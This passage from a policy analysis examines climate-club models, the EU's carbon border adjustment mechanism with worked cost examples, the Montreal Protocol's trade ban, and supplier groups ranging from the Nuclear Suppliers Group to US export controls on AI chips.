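| EU | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |
| Ideal price, no free-riding | $156 | 41.0% | 100% |

Retaliation does not break up these clubs. The members together buy much of what a country sells, so a country that retaliates alone loses more than they do. Since every country eventually joins, members never have to levy the penalties.

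The founders do not need to be able to coerce every country at the start. When the European Union and the United States found the club at $53, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, because they trade heavily with one or both. Their markets then add to the pressure on Russia and the rest of Latin America. China joins towards the end, and Australia and India join last. It makes sense to approach the founders' closest trading partners first and leave distant or reluctant countries until the club has grown.

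The price of $89 depends on the strong assumption that founders keep their commitments. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check only that each founder is better off than under existing policies, but a founder might do even better by leaving while the others carry on. The reported results, which range from 33% to 68% of the ideal cut, are therefore best read as what each group could achieve if no founder left.

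### Leaving some countries out

Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, chooses the members, carbon price and tariff together to maximize world welfare. Members of the best club set a carbon price of about $110 a tonne and a 50% tariff on goods from non-members. The club includes almost every country but leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Iran and some former Soviet states. If no country could free-ride, the best price would be $130 a tonne.

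Bourany leaves these countries out because a tariff can't take away more than a country gains from trade. In his model, a European country that left a worldwide agreement at about $130 without penalty would gain 1.5% of its consumption, while Russia or a Middle Eastern oil producer would gain close to 4%. A 500% tariff from everyone else would reduce consumption by more than 5% in Europe and East Asia, but by less in Russia and the Middle East, which trade less. Raising the tariff further would make almost no difference to these producers.

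A club can relax its rule to win over states that would otherwise refuse to join. Bourany calculates that the carbon price would have to fall to around $50 for Russia to join, and the rest of the world would then emit far more. His smaller club, which excludes Russia, cuts emissions by 38% and secures about 90% of the welfare gain that would be available if there were no free-riding.

Members can change this result by also putting a tariff on oil and gas, which threatens the income that these producers care about most. A country that is barely affected by a general tariff may still depend heavily on selling one product. Bourany finds that with the added tariff, every country joins at a higher carbon price.

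Bourany's main results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. If they retaliate together, countries have even more reason to leave a club that combines a high carbon price with a moderate tariff. A large enough club can overcome this by threatening to escalate.

The tariffs in these models range from about 2% to 50%, so a designer can't simply copy a figure from one of them. The tariffs differ partly because the rules differ in strictness. Nordhaus tested no tariff above 10%, so his club's failure at $100 is compatible with Bourany's success at $110.

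### Asking less of outsiders than of founders

The clubs described by Bourany and by Farrokhi and Lashkaripour rely on very large memberships. Iverson's *Tiered Climate Clubs* (2024) proposes a design for founders who cannot expect many others to join as equals. A small first tier sets its own carbon price, and every other country must charge a fixed fraction of that price, called the match rate, or face tariffs.

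The lighter demand makes compliance cheaper and gives the founders a reason to do more, because whenever they raise their own price, the rest of the world must raise its price too. Iverson compares this to a charity appeal in which a large donor matches each gift.

Spreading emissions cuts across more countries also greatly lowers the total cost, because the first cuts in any country are the cheapest. The European Union and the United States produce about 22% of the world's carbon dioxide. If they made all of the world's cuts themselves, the total cost would be about eleven times the lowest possible. If other countries adopted a carbon price only a tenth as high as theirs, the cost would be about two and a half times the lowest possible.

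In Iverson's main case, the European Union and the United States form the first tier and demand a match rate of 42%. He puts the harm from a tonne at $120. The founders charge 60% of that, or $72, and most other countries charge about $30. The world then makes about a third of the efficient cut, compared with 7% when every country acts alone. An ordinary club of the same two founders, with nobody else joining, would reach only 9%.

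The match rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Iverson assumes that founders can demand a rate equal to their share of world output without starting a trade war, and he calls the formula ad hoc. To check whether it is plausible, he calculates the tariff each country would need to face. Britain and Canada, which sell a lot to the founders, would need to face less than 1%, while Australia and Brazil would need to face nearly 5%. These tariffs are modest, but they show little about how a government would react to being threatened.

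The United States is harder to keep to its full commitment. The European Union would have to threaten a tariff of more than 7%, or less than 4% if Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia joined in the threat. Iverson cites earlier work by Böhringer and Rutherford, which concluded that the United States might be "too big to punish" if the European Union and China tried to force it back into the Paris climate agreement. If the founders impose no penalties on each other, the world makes only 16% of the efficient cut, about half as much as when they do.

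Iverson also casts doubt on China as a founder. In his model, China gains almost $70 billion a year if it stays in the second tier and loses about $10 billion if it joins the first. The clubs differ in design, so this does not refute the $89 result. But it suggests that China, whose membership would strengthen the club most, may have good reason to let others found it.

### What the models leave out

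These models treat a government as a single decision-maker that wants the best economic result for its country. In the American example, joining leaves the nation $44.1 billion better off, but much of the gain goes to the treasury, while companies and households that burn fossil fuel pay for the cuts. The losers may have more influence over the decision than the winners. Nordhaus also assumes that governments ratify and carry out what they negotiate, but the United States helped design the Kyoto Protocol and never ratified it.

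The model also assumes that every government that joins charges the carbon price and that members always collect the tariff. In practice, a government might announce the price and then exempt its largest emitters or refund them through subsidies. If the other members had only an even chance of catching the United States doing this and imposing the 4% tariff, the expected penalty would fall from $15.6 billion to $7.8 billion, less than the $8.2 billion it would save by not complying. The United States might still comply in order to tax other outsiders, but only while some countries remained outside the club.

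The models also leave out rivalry. Their governments care only about their own income. A real government may accept a loss if its rival loses more, or refuse a profitable rule because a rival wrote it. Existing hostility also weakens the threat, since a country can only lose market access it still has. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's data predate the tariff war between the United States and China that began in 2018. A Chinese exporter that already pays a high American duty has less to fear from a new one.

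Nordhaus's model assumes that damage rises steadily with each tonne emitted, which is probably its most serious limitation when applied to other dangers. He notes that a catastrophic threshold would raise different problems. Many combinations of national cuts could keep the world below the threshold, and a membership that survived one departure might not survive several countries leaving and joining at once. His results therefore offer little guidance on risks where one violator can cause a disaster.

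### Fitting founders, penalty and strictness together

All the same, the models share a piece of reasoning that should carry over to other subjects. An outsider joins if

cost of obeying − its own benefit from obeying < loss from the penalty + benefits of membership.

Suppose a country sells the members goods worth 10% of its national output. A 5% tariff can cost it at most about 0.5% of output, because it could cut its prices by the amount of the duty and sell as much as before. If following the rule costs it 1% of output, net of its own benefit from doing so, and membership brings nothing else, it will stay out. To bring it in, the founders could double the tariff, recruit more members that together buy as much from the country as the founders do, or relax the rule. If the cost of following the rule rises with the square of its strictness, making it 30% less demanding cuts that cost by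 about half, to roughly the most the 5% tariff can cost the country.

Choosing founders should therefore start with identifying the outsiders whose compliance the club needs, especially those for which complying would cost the most. The most useful founders are the countries that buy the most from these outsiders. A large economy adds little pressure if it buys mainly from countries that would have joined anyway. Founders should also be able to follow the rule themselves at fairly low cost. The European Union belongs to every stable first tier in Iverson's results, partly because it has a large market and low emissions relative to its output.

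Founders also need leverage over one another. If one is too large for the others to punish, the others can recruit more countries to help impose penalties, as Iverson suggests, without asking those countries to meet the founders' stricter standard. If that isn't possible, they should plan for what the largest founder would do in its own interest.

As long as a penalty tariff profits the members, they have little reason to shirk, and the main danger is retaliation. A tariff too high to be profitable costs them money to impose. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour point out that the harshest possible sanctions have an uncertain effect on a club. They make staying outside more costly, but they also make membership less attractive, since members sacrifice their own income to hurt outsiders.

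The strictness of the rule needs the most careful estimate. When Nordhaus varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three, the results at $50 and $100 changed a lot, while varying the most profitable tariff by a factor of six made almost no difference. Founders who are unsure of the cost of cutting emissions would do better to start with a moderate rule and tighten it as members join and compliance becomes cheaper. Iverson recommends the same approach to the match rate. This approach suits problems like climate change, where a few years of partial effort still do some good.

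How far the founders can compromise depends on how much non-compliance is tolerable. Bourany's club can leave out four oil producers because the world still gains from other countries' emissions cuts. If a single actor not bound by the rules could cause a catastrophe, the founders would have to satisfy the inequality for even the most reluctant country. A rule mild enough for that country to accept may be too weak to prevent the disaster. If so, the founders need a penalty that threatens something the country values more than its exports.

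## Border charges and trade bans in operation

No government has yet imposed a uniform climate tariff like the one Nordhaus proposed, but two measures in force come fairly close. The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) has charged for the emissions in certain imported goods since January 2026. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, instead targets non-member countries, with which it forbids its members to trade in ozone-depleting chemicals.

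### From shipment to payment

Steelworks, cement plants and other heavy industry in the EU must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. CBAM puts a similar cost on imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. For manufactured goods, it counts emissions from the production process. It leaves out emissions from the electricity a factory buys, except in the case of cement and fertilisers, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025). This can exclude up to 70% of the emissions from making aluminium.

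The importer owes the money, although it will try to pass the cost back to the producer. If the producer measures its emissions and an accredited verifier confirms them, the importer can declare that figure. Otherwise it uses a default value for the product and country of origin. The EU marks up steel defaults by 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. According to Greensutra's *What is the CBAM mark-up on steel default values?*, the mark-up is meant to account for plants that emit more than their national average, which would otherwise gain by not measuring.

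European plants still receive some of their allowances free, so importers may deduct a matching amount. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets a benchmark for each product and multiplies it by a factor that falls as the free allowances disappear. The factor is 97.5% in 2026 and reaches zero in 2034. For each tonne of steel, the importer pays

(e − f × b) × P − c,

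where e is the emissions from making it, f the factor, b the benchmark, P the price of a certificate covering one tonne of carbon dioxide, and c any carbon price already paid abroad. EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives the same formula in words. The regulation also applies a correction factor to the benchmark, which the example below takes to be one.

Suppose 10,000 tonnes of Chinese steel slab, a semi-finished product that mills roll into sheet, arrived in the second quarter of 2026. EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch* gives a default of 3.167 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of slab, which the mark-up raises to 3.48. The benchmark for slab from a blast furnace is 1.364, which gives a deduction of 1.33. The Irish EPA's *CBAM Certificates* lists a certificate price of €75.28 for that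 quarter. The
second column of figures applies if the mill can prove emissions of 2 tonnes per tonne of slab, and the third if it has also paid €10 at home for each tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Per tonne of slab | Default emissions | Measured emissions | Measured, with a carbon price paid at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (tonnes) | 3.48 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Deduction (tonnes) | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
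| Emissions charged (tonnes) | 2.15 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cost at €75.28 | €162 | €50 | €50 |
| Credit | none | none | €20 |
| Payment | €162 | €50 | €30 |
| Payment for 10,000 tonnes | €1.62 million | €0.50 million | €0.30 million |

OPIS's *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote* describes a shipload of Indian hot-rolled coil that an Italian buyer agreed to take in December 2025 for about €430 a tonne. The EU's carbon border charge would add €270 a tonne if calculated on default emissions values. The buyer would save €112 a tonne if the mill proved its actual emissions.

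The deduction currently weakens the reward for changing how steel is made, because slab made from scrap has a benchmark of only 0.066 tonnes. A mill that cut its emissions from 2 tonnes to 0.2 per tonne of steel by switching to scrap would reduce the charge by about €40 per tonne of steel, although the avoided emissions would be worth about €135 at the certificate price. The reward will approach the full amount as free allowances disappear.

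No importer has paid anything yet. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027, according to Silva's *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026). Importers must declare their 2026 emissions and surrender the certificates by 30 September 2027. The penalty is €100 for each tonne they fail to cover, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The EU was still correcting its default values in July 2026. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) reproduces an explanation in which the Commission admits to transcription mistakes and to missing entries that made it impossible to calculate some deductions correctly. Governments planning a similar charge may need several years for this kind of work.

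### Why this is not a climate club

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges for the emissions in a product and does not penalise a country for staying out. A clean mill in a country with no climate policy pays little, while a dirty mill in a country with a modest carbon price pays the difference between that price and the EU's. A few neighbours that share or link to the EU's carbon market are exempt. Other countries cannot obtain an exemption by adopting a policy, and can reduce the bill only by the carbon price their producers actually pay.

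CBAM puts limited pressure on foreign governments because it applies only to certain goods exported to Europe. If a country makes 100 million tonnes of steel a year and sells three million to Europe, CBAM applies to 3% of its steel and to none of its power stations, cars or farms. Nordhaus's flat tariff would apply to all the country's exports to the club.

However, the credit gives governments a reason to act. If they do not charge for the carbon in exported steel, the EU will, and it will keep the money. On three million tonnes of exports like the measured slab above, the payments come to about €150 million a year. A government could collect some of that itself without making its exporters worse off in Europe. Extending the price to the other 97 million tonnes would earn no further credit from the EU, though an emissions trading system would normally cover all the plants in an industry.

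### Extending the charge, and suspending it

The group applying border charges is growing slowly. Iceland and Norway, whose heavy industry already takes part in the EU's carbon market, will join CBAM in January 2027. Britain starts its own version that year. Its illustrative rates, published in October, would cost importers much less than the EU's, according to *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026).

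On 1 December 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border charge to 417 more products made largely of steel or aluminium from January 2028. Otherwise, a foreign firm could avoid the charge by turning its steel into simple parts before shipping it. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) lists the tests for including a product. Carbon must account for at least 5% of the product's cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions. The annual value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion. Both institutions still have to formally adopt the deal.

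They also had to settle a dispute over whether the Commission may suspend the charge. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a clause, Article 27a, that would let it temporarily exempt goods from the charge in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". EUROMETAL's *EU Commission pushes ahead with clause to temporarily suspend goods from CBAM* notes that the clause, as first drafted, could apply retroactively to 1 January 2026. The pressure to suspend the charge came mainly from farmers, who need fertiliser. Buyers had stockpiled it before charging began, and S&P Global recorded the German price of one common nitrogen fertiliser rising from €300 to €350 a tonne in the last quarter of 2025. *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch* (Makuch, 2026) reports that national governments then asked the Commission to use the clause to hold fertiliser prices down.

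Companies that had invested in cleaner production objected to the clause. Groups representing producers inside and outside the EU asked for it to be removed in the Hydrogen Council's *CBAM Article27a Joint Letter* (2026). Mohammed Chahim, who drafted the Parliament's position, said that keeping it would mean "game over for low-carbon industry investments in Europe", according to Argus' *EU parliament committee opposes CBAM suspension clause* (2026). The farm lobby Copa Cogeca called the clause farmers' "only crisis safety valve", as Argus' *Farmers call for CBAM fertilizer suspension clause* (2026) reports. Member states were willing to keep the clause if the Commission could act only after prices had risen by more than half.

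The Parliament voted against the suspension clause in September, but the December deal restores a narrower version. The full text is unpublished, but Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, cites an industry specialist who says that import prices would have to stay 62% above their five-year average for six months, and that a suspension could last at most one year in ten. If so, a clean producer could lose its advantage at most a tenth of the time, and only when high prices were already helping it. The narrower clause would therefore do much less harm to the incentive to invest than the open-ended power in the first draft.

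The charge raises costs for farmers and manufacturers inside the EU, who can lobby against it every year. Outsiders will invest in cleaner plants only if they expect the charge to survive that lobbying.

### What outsiders have done so far

Türkiye offers the best evidence that the charge has influenced a government. It is the second-largest exporter of covered goods to the EU by tonnage (Oral, 2026, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*). In July 2025 it passed a climate law that provides for emissions trading. EU rules on crediting foreign carbon prices now explicitly include the Turkish system, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026). Türkiye's response fits the theory well, because it has a lot to lose in the European market and can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU.

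In *CBAM turns inward*, a commentary from October 2026, Moreschi and Medinilla also see the prospect of credits as a reason for carbon pricing in Brazil and China, but the case is weaker there. Brazil passed its emissions trading law in December 2024. China extended its national system from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and CBAM covers all three. But China had planned to add these industries years before the EU proposed its charge, and Europe buys only a small share of their output. CBAM may have influenced the timing more than the decision. Oliveira (2026) reports in *Mexico aims for 2027 ETS launch* that Mexico also plans to launch emissions trading in 2027, with low initial prices. Mexico sells most of its exports to the United States, so counting every new carbon market as a success for CBAM would exaggerate its effect.

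The credit also depends on what producers actually pay, so a country can pass a carbon pricing law and earn almost no credit. If a government charges €10 a tonne but gives a mill free allowances for 95% of its emissions, the mill pays an average of 50 cents a tonne, and its European customer can deduct no more than that. The Commission also proposed letting importers use international carbon credits under the Paris Agreement, but Moreschi and Medinilla note that both the Parliament and the Council rejected the idea. The reform also explicitly limits exemptions through trade agreements, so non-members have little to bargain over.

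India has opposed the charge most persistently. India and South Africa object that the EU acted unilaterally, and the dispute flared up at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described growing worldwide opposition and an EU weakened by its own retreat on climate policy. Indian mills have good reason to complain about the default emission values. Greensutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?* gives 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of hot-rolled flat steel before the mark-up. SteelOrbis' *Stable EU HRC prices contrast with weak trading and CBAM-driven anxiety* used draft figures to put the charge on Indian coil at around €230 a tonne, compared with little more than €80 for coil from Türkiye or Vietnam.

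Yet India has also been developing a carbon credit trading scheme. It sets targets for emissions per tonne of output, and firms buy credits only if they miss their targets. Most of their emissions would carry no charge, so there would be little to deduct from the CBAM charge in Europe. India may still oppose CBAM even if it has a domestic carbon market.

### Sending the cleaner goods to Europe

A company can reduce the border charges it pays without cutting its emissions by sending its cleaner products to Europe. Trade officials call this resource shuffling. Suppose a firm has two mills that each make five million tonnes of steel a year. One emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other emits three. Europe buys a million tonnes from each. When charging starts, the firm supplies all two million from the cleaner mill and sends more of the dirtier steel to customers elsewhere.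 Average emissions per tonne of steel Europe imports fall from two tonnes to one, but the firm's total emissions stay at 20 million tonnes.

Shuffling stops working when demand for clean goods in the regulated market exceeds the existing supply. In the example, Europe would have to buy more than five million tonnes before the firm had to clean up its second mill. The world steel market is far from that point. Electric furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, already make more than a quarter of the world's steel, many times what Europe imports. California faced the same problem after it began pricing the carbon in imported electricity in 2013. Its utilities could give up power from coal plants in neighbouring states while those plants went on running for other customers.

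Nobody yet knows how much steel or aluminium firms have redirected because of CBAM, since importers will not declare their 2026 emissions until 2027. Even so, the December deal gives the Commission stronger powers against harmful shuffling. The reform would also count the emissions in factory scrap, because leaving them out lets a producer make recycled metal look cleaner than it is. Moreschi and Medinilla warn that risk criteria for whole countries could limit the use of measured emissions.

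If the EU refused measured emissions figures from a high-risk country, a clean mill there would pay the same charge as a dirty one. Because the mill could no longer avoid the charge through its own efforts, it would have a stronger reason to press its government for better rules. The charge would work more like a club's penalty on a country, and would cause more of the resentment that such penalties provoke.

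### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol penalised non-members by restricting trade with them. It required its parties to phase out CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosols) and some related chemicals. From 1990, Article 4 banned imports of these substances from non-parties, and from 1993 it banned exports to them. Parties also agreed to stop importing listed products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators. A non-party could be exempted from the bans without joining if it followed the controls and supplied data to prove it.

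The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible, because an inspector cannot tell from a circuit board how a factory cleaned it. CBAM faces a similar problem because it charges for emissions from production, which an inspector cannot see in the finished steel. The EU therefore needs verifiers, benchmarks and thousands of default values.

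The ozone treaty's accounting rules also discouraged parties from diverting CFCs to non-parties. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so selling CFCs to them did not help it meet its target.

The parties hardly ever had to use the ban because almost everyone joined. The protocol could enter into force only when countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the main producers were members from the start. A developing country that made no CFCs would lose its supplies within a few years if it stayed out, but if it joined, it could keep buying them and had ten extra years to meet the controls. China joined in 1991, and South Korea and India in 1992, before the export ban took effect. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

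It is hard to say how much of this the ban explains, because other incentives began at about the same time. For rich countries it probably explains little. The US government expected the health benefits of phasing out CFCs to exceed the costs many times over, even if the United States acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and substitutes were cheaper than many firms had feared. In the inequality from the previous section, these countries' net cost of obeying was negative, so they needed no penalty.

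Money mattered a great deal to poorer countries. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both countries had refused to accept the treaty without help. Funding could explain their accession at least as well as fear of the ban could.

The ban's effect is clearer where money played a smaller part. South Korea had an export industry to protect and had been expanding its CFC production. Taiwan could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it applied the controls anyway to avoid losing its trade. Scott Barrett, whose review of environmental treaties Nordhaus relies on, gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for full participation. The ban also removed the incentive to move production to countries outside the treaty, which membership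 figures do not show.

Cheap substitutes seem to have made the rule acceptable, while the fund paid for countries that could not afford it and the ban seems to have deterred those that might have profited from staying out. Without the substitutes and the fund, the ban would have had to outweigh a much larger cost of joining, and members might have been less willing to enforce it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends the protocol to the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, uses the same combination. Its ban on trade with non-parties starts only in 2033, yet most countries have already ratified.

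### Telling changed conduct from diverted trade

Cleaner imports alone are weak evidence that an outsider's industry has become cleaner. A designer has to look at the whole industry, including the plants that sell nothing to the club.

| What to watch | Trade is being diverted | Conduct is changing |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the whole industry | Exports to the club get cleaner but the total does not fall | The total falls relative to output |
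| Where dirtier goods go | Sales to other markets rise by about as much as sales to the club fall | Sales of dirtier goods shrink everywhere |
| Supply of compliant goods | The club buys a larger share of the same supply | Firms convert plants or build cleaner ones |
| The outsider's own rule | It covers only exports, or the government refunds what it collects | It covers domestic sales and firms bear the cost |

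The comparison should start before anyone expects the measure. European buyers stockpiled fertiliser in late 2025, so a drop in imports early in 2026 could just mean that their warehouses were full. Comparing covered industries with similar uncovered ones in the same country also helps. If Turkish steelworks cut emissions much faster than Turkish glassworks after 2026, CBAM would be a more likely cause than a general fall in the price of clean power.

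CBAM's records cannot settle the question, because importers declare only the goods that enter the EU. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to report national production as well as trade, so its members can see whether global production of a chemical is falling. A club that charges for emissions could require similar reporting by accepting a mill's measured figures only if the mill's owner also reports output and emissions for its other mills.

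## Withholding supplies that outsiders need

A club's tariffs do little harm to a country that sells little to its members, but that country may still need goods that only the members make. A supplier group is a set of states that jointly withhold such goods from buyers who do not meet their conditions. The longest-running groups try to stop weapons from spreading. Since 2022 the United States and a few allies have used similar methods to limit China's supply of the chips used to train and run advanced AI.

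### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium it had extracted from the spent fuel of a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. As Reitmann (2025) recounts in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, seven supplier states began meeting in London the following year. They included France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so did not belong to an older suppliers' committee that the treaty's parties had set up. The group now has 48 member governments.

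Members first agree on what to control. One list covers equipment made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. In 1992, after discovering that Iraq had imported ordinary industrial goods and diverted them to a secret weapons programme, they added a second list. It covers valves, pumps, lasers and other goods with both nuclear and civilian uses, but only the advanced versions that a weapons programme would want. Technical experts propose adding products, or removing those that have become too common to control. Since 2004 a catch-all rule has let governments stop unlisted goods that they believe are going to a weapons programme.

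Each government then licenses its own exporters. The group does not vote on individual sales or carry out inspections, and it has no secretariat. Its guidelines are not legally binding, so members write them into national law.

A licence for nuclear equipment requires the buyer's government to promise not to use the equipment for explosives and to guard it against theft. Since 1992 any buyer other than the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises has also had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear activities, including those that use no imported goods. The buyer needs the supplier's consent to pass on the most sensitive items, and the next buyer must make the same promises. Members, most of which import nuclear goods, also give these assurances when they buy from one another, according to the group's account of itself in the IAEA's *Communication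 Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

When a member refuses to license an item on the second list, it notifies the others, and any member that receives the same request must consult it before approving the sale. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. Without it, a buyer could try one supplier after another until someone agreed, and the government that refused would lose the sale without keeping the item from the buyer. Suppliers should also be especially reluctant to send sensitive technology to a state where more than one member has an active refusal against a local buyer, according to wording reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank.

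These controls affect little of world trade. By Reitmann's figures, export controls of every kind covered 2% of the European Union's exports in 2022, and governments blocked 0.04%. Nearly all the group's refusals concern countries with nuclear programmes that inspectors cannot see. Members therefore give up few sales, which helps explain why the group has lasted fifty years. But the United States, Russia and China all belong to it, and Reitmann reports that members share less information as relations between them worsen, so a buyer refused by one member may find another member that does not know about the refusal.

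### The exception for India

The 1992 condition forced countries outside the treaty to choose between nuclear weapons and foreign nuclear supplies, as Varadarajan (2008) explains in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*. India kept its weapons programme, tested again in 1998 and built its own reactors. The condition made this policy harder to sustain, and by 2008 the reactors were short of uranium.

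The United States wanted closer ties with India, and from 2005 it sought to exempt India from the group's rule. When members met in Vienna in September 2008 to discuss an American draft, some would not agree to it. Before the second day's talks, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, reaffirmed in a statement India's moratorium on testing and its policy of not spreading enrichment technology, according to Pacific Forum (2019). The members adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records.

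India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, admit inspectors to the civilian plants, follow the group's export rules and continue its moratorium. In return it could buy nuclear goods for the inspected plants. Some members also wanted an explicit ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs. The Arms Control Association reports that they dropped this demand at the United States' urging, partly because members expected to adopt a general rule that would exclude India anyway. India signed a nuclear agreement with France before the end of the month and one with the United States in October.

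The exemption shows that withholding supplies can win concessions, but these were much smaller than the original demand. India obtained the supplies by waiting until a powerful member wanted its friendship. Any member could have blocked the exemption, but none did once the United States had made it a priority.

Members had already interpreted the rules loosely without asking for an exemption. The guidelines allow sales that are needed for a reactor's safety or were agreed before 1992. Russia used both clauses to supply India, and in 2004 China used the pre-1992 clause to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the old agreements contained no promise to supply anything. They could not stop the sales, because each government licenses its own exports.

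### Goods with many civilian uses

The Australia Group, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, applies much the same procedure to chemicals, biological agents and related equipment. Most of the goods on its lists have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step, and a fermenter used to make vaccines can also grow anthrax. A ban would hurt hospitals and the members' own manufacturers, so licensing officers look at the customer, the quantity and the stated purpose.

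The success of this kind of control depends on how much the officers know about the buyer. A patient buyer can split an order among front companies, as the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network did with centrifuge parts. The Australia Group probably makes chemical and biological weapons slower and more expensive to produce, but it cannot stop a competent chemical industry from making them.

### When withholding works

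A supplier has to weigh a certain sale against a harm that its refusal may not prevent. Suppose that the sale is worth S to the supplier, that the buyer's success would do the supplier harm worth H, and that n other suppliers could fill the order, each with an independent probability q of doing so. The refusal makes a difference only if all the others refuse too, so the supplier gains by refusing when

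H × (1 − q)^n > S.

Suppose the sale is worth $100 million, the harm is $1 billion, and each other supplier has a 30% chance (q) of selling. With five other suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is about 17%. Refusing then prevents about $170 million of harm on average, which is more than the sale is worth, so the supplier should refuse. With ten, the chance falls below 3%, and the sale is worth more than the harm that refusing would prevent. If members tell each other about their refusals and this cuts q to 5%, the chance that all ten refuse rises to about 60%, and refusing is again the better choice. A supplier group therefore needs either few suppliers or a way to make each one less likely to sell.

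Withholding a supply also works only if buyers cannot quickly find a substitute. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. As Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*, this failed because academics published the methods and programmers copied the software. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Uranium enrichment has spread far more slowly, because a country that has the published physics still needs the machines and the skill to run them.

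Members must also be able to detect shipments. This is easier for reactors, which arrive in pieces over several years, than for chips, since a smuggler can carry a few dozen in a suitcase. Finally, each member must gain more from withholding the goods than from selling them. This is least likely for a member that makes most of the goods but fears the buyer least, and its partners may have to compensate or threaten it.

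### Chips and the machines that make them

Advanced AI chips have very few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. American and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment.

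In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to export AI chips above a performance threshold, or machines for making advanced chips, to China. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections, until the government tightened the threshold a year later. The 2023 revision also extended the licensing of chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The revision applied the chip controls to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the government confirmed this reach in May 2026, after a later change had left it in doubt.

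The United States could not control exports of chipmaking machines alone. The Dutch government had never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced model to China, but Chinese factories could make fairly advanced chips with older models. Early in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align their controls. Japan began licensing 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began licensing the better of ASML's older machines in September. Chinese buyers used the delay and the remaining gaps in the controls to stockpile machines, and in early 2024 they accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales. Members of a supplier group should therefore settle the details before they announce a control.

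American law also applies to goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a factory in Taiwan that makes an AI chip with American machines or software needs an American licence to send it to China. The rule lets Washington control foreign companies whose governments have not agreed to the restrictions. It also gives those governments a reason to adopt similar controls. When the United States extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose own controls it considered adequate.

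In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms for access to AI chips through its diffusion rule. The rule gave 18 close allies preferential access, cut off countries under an arms embargo almost completely, and capped the computing power that everyone else could import. It also controlled the trained parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. Most obligations were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Industry and allies subject to the cap objected, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

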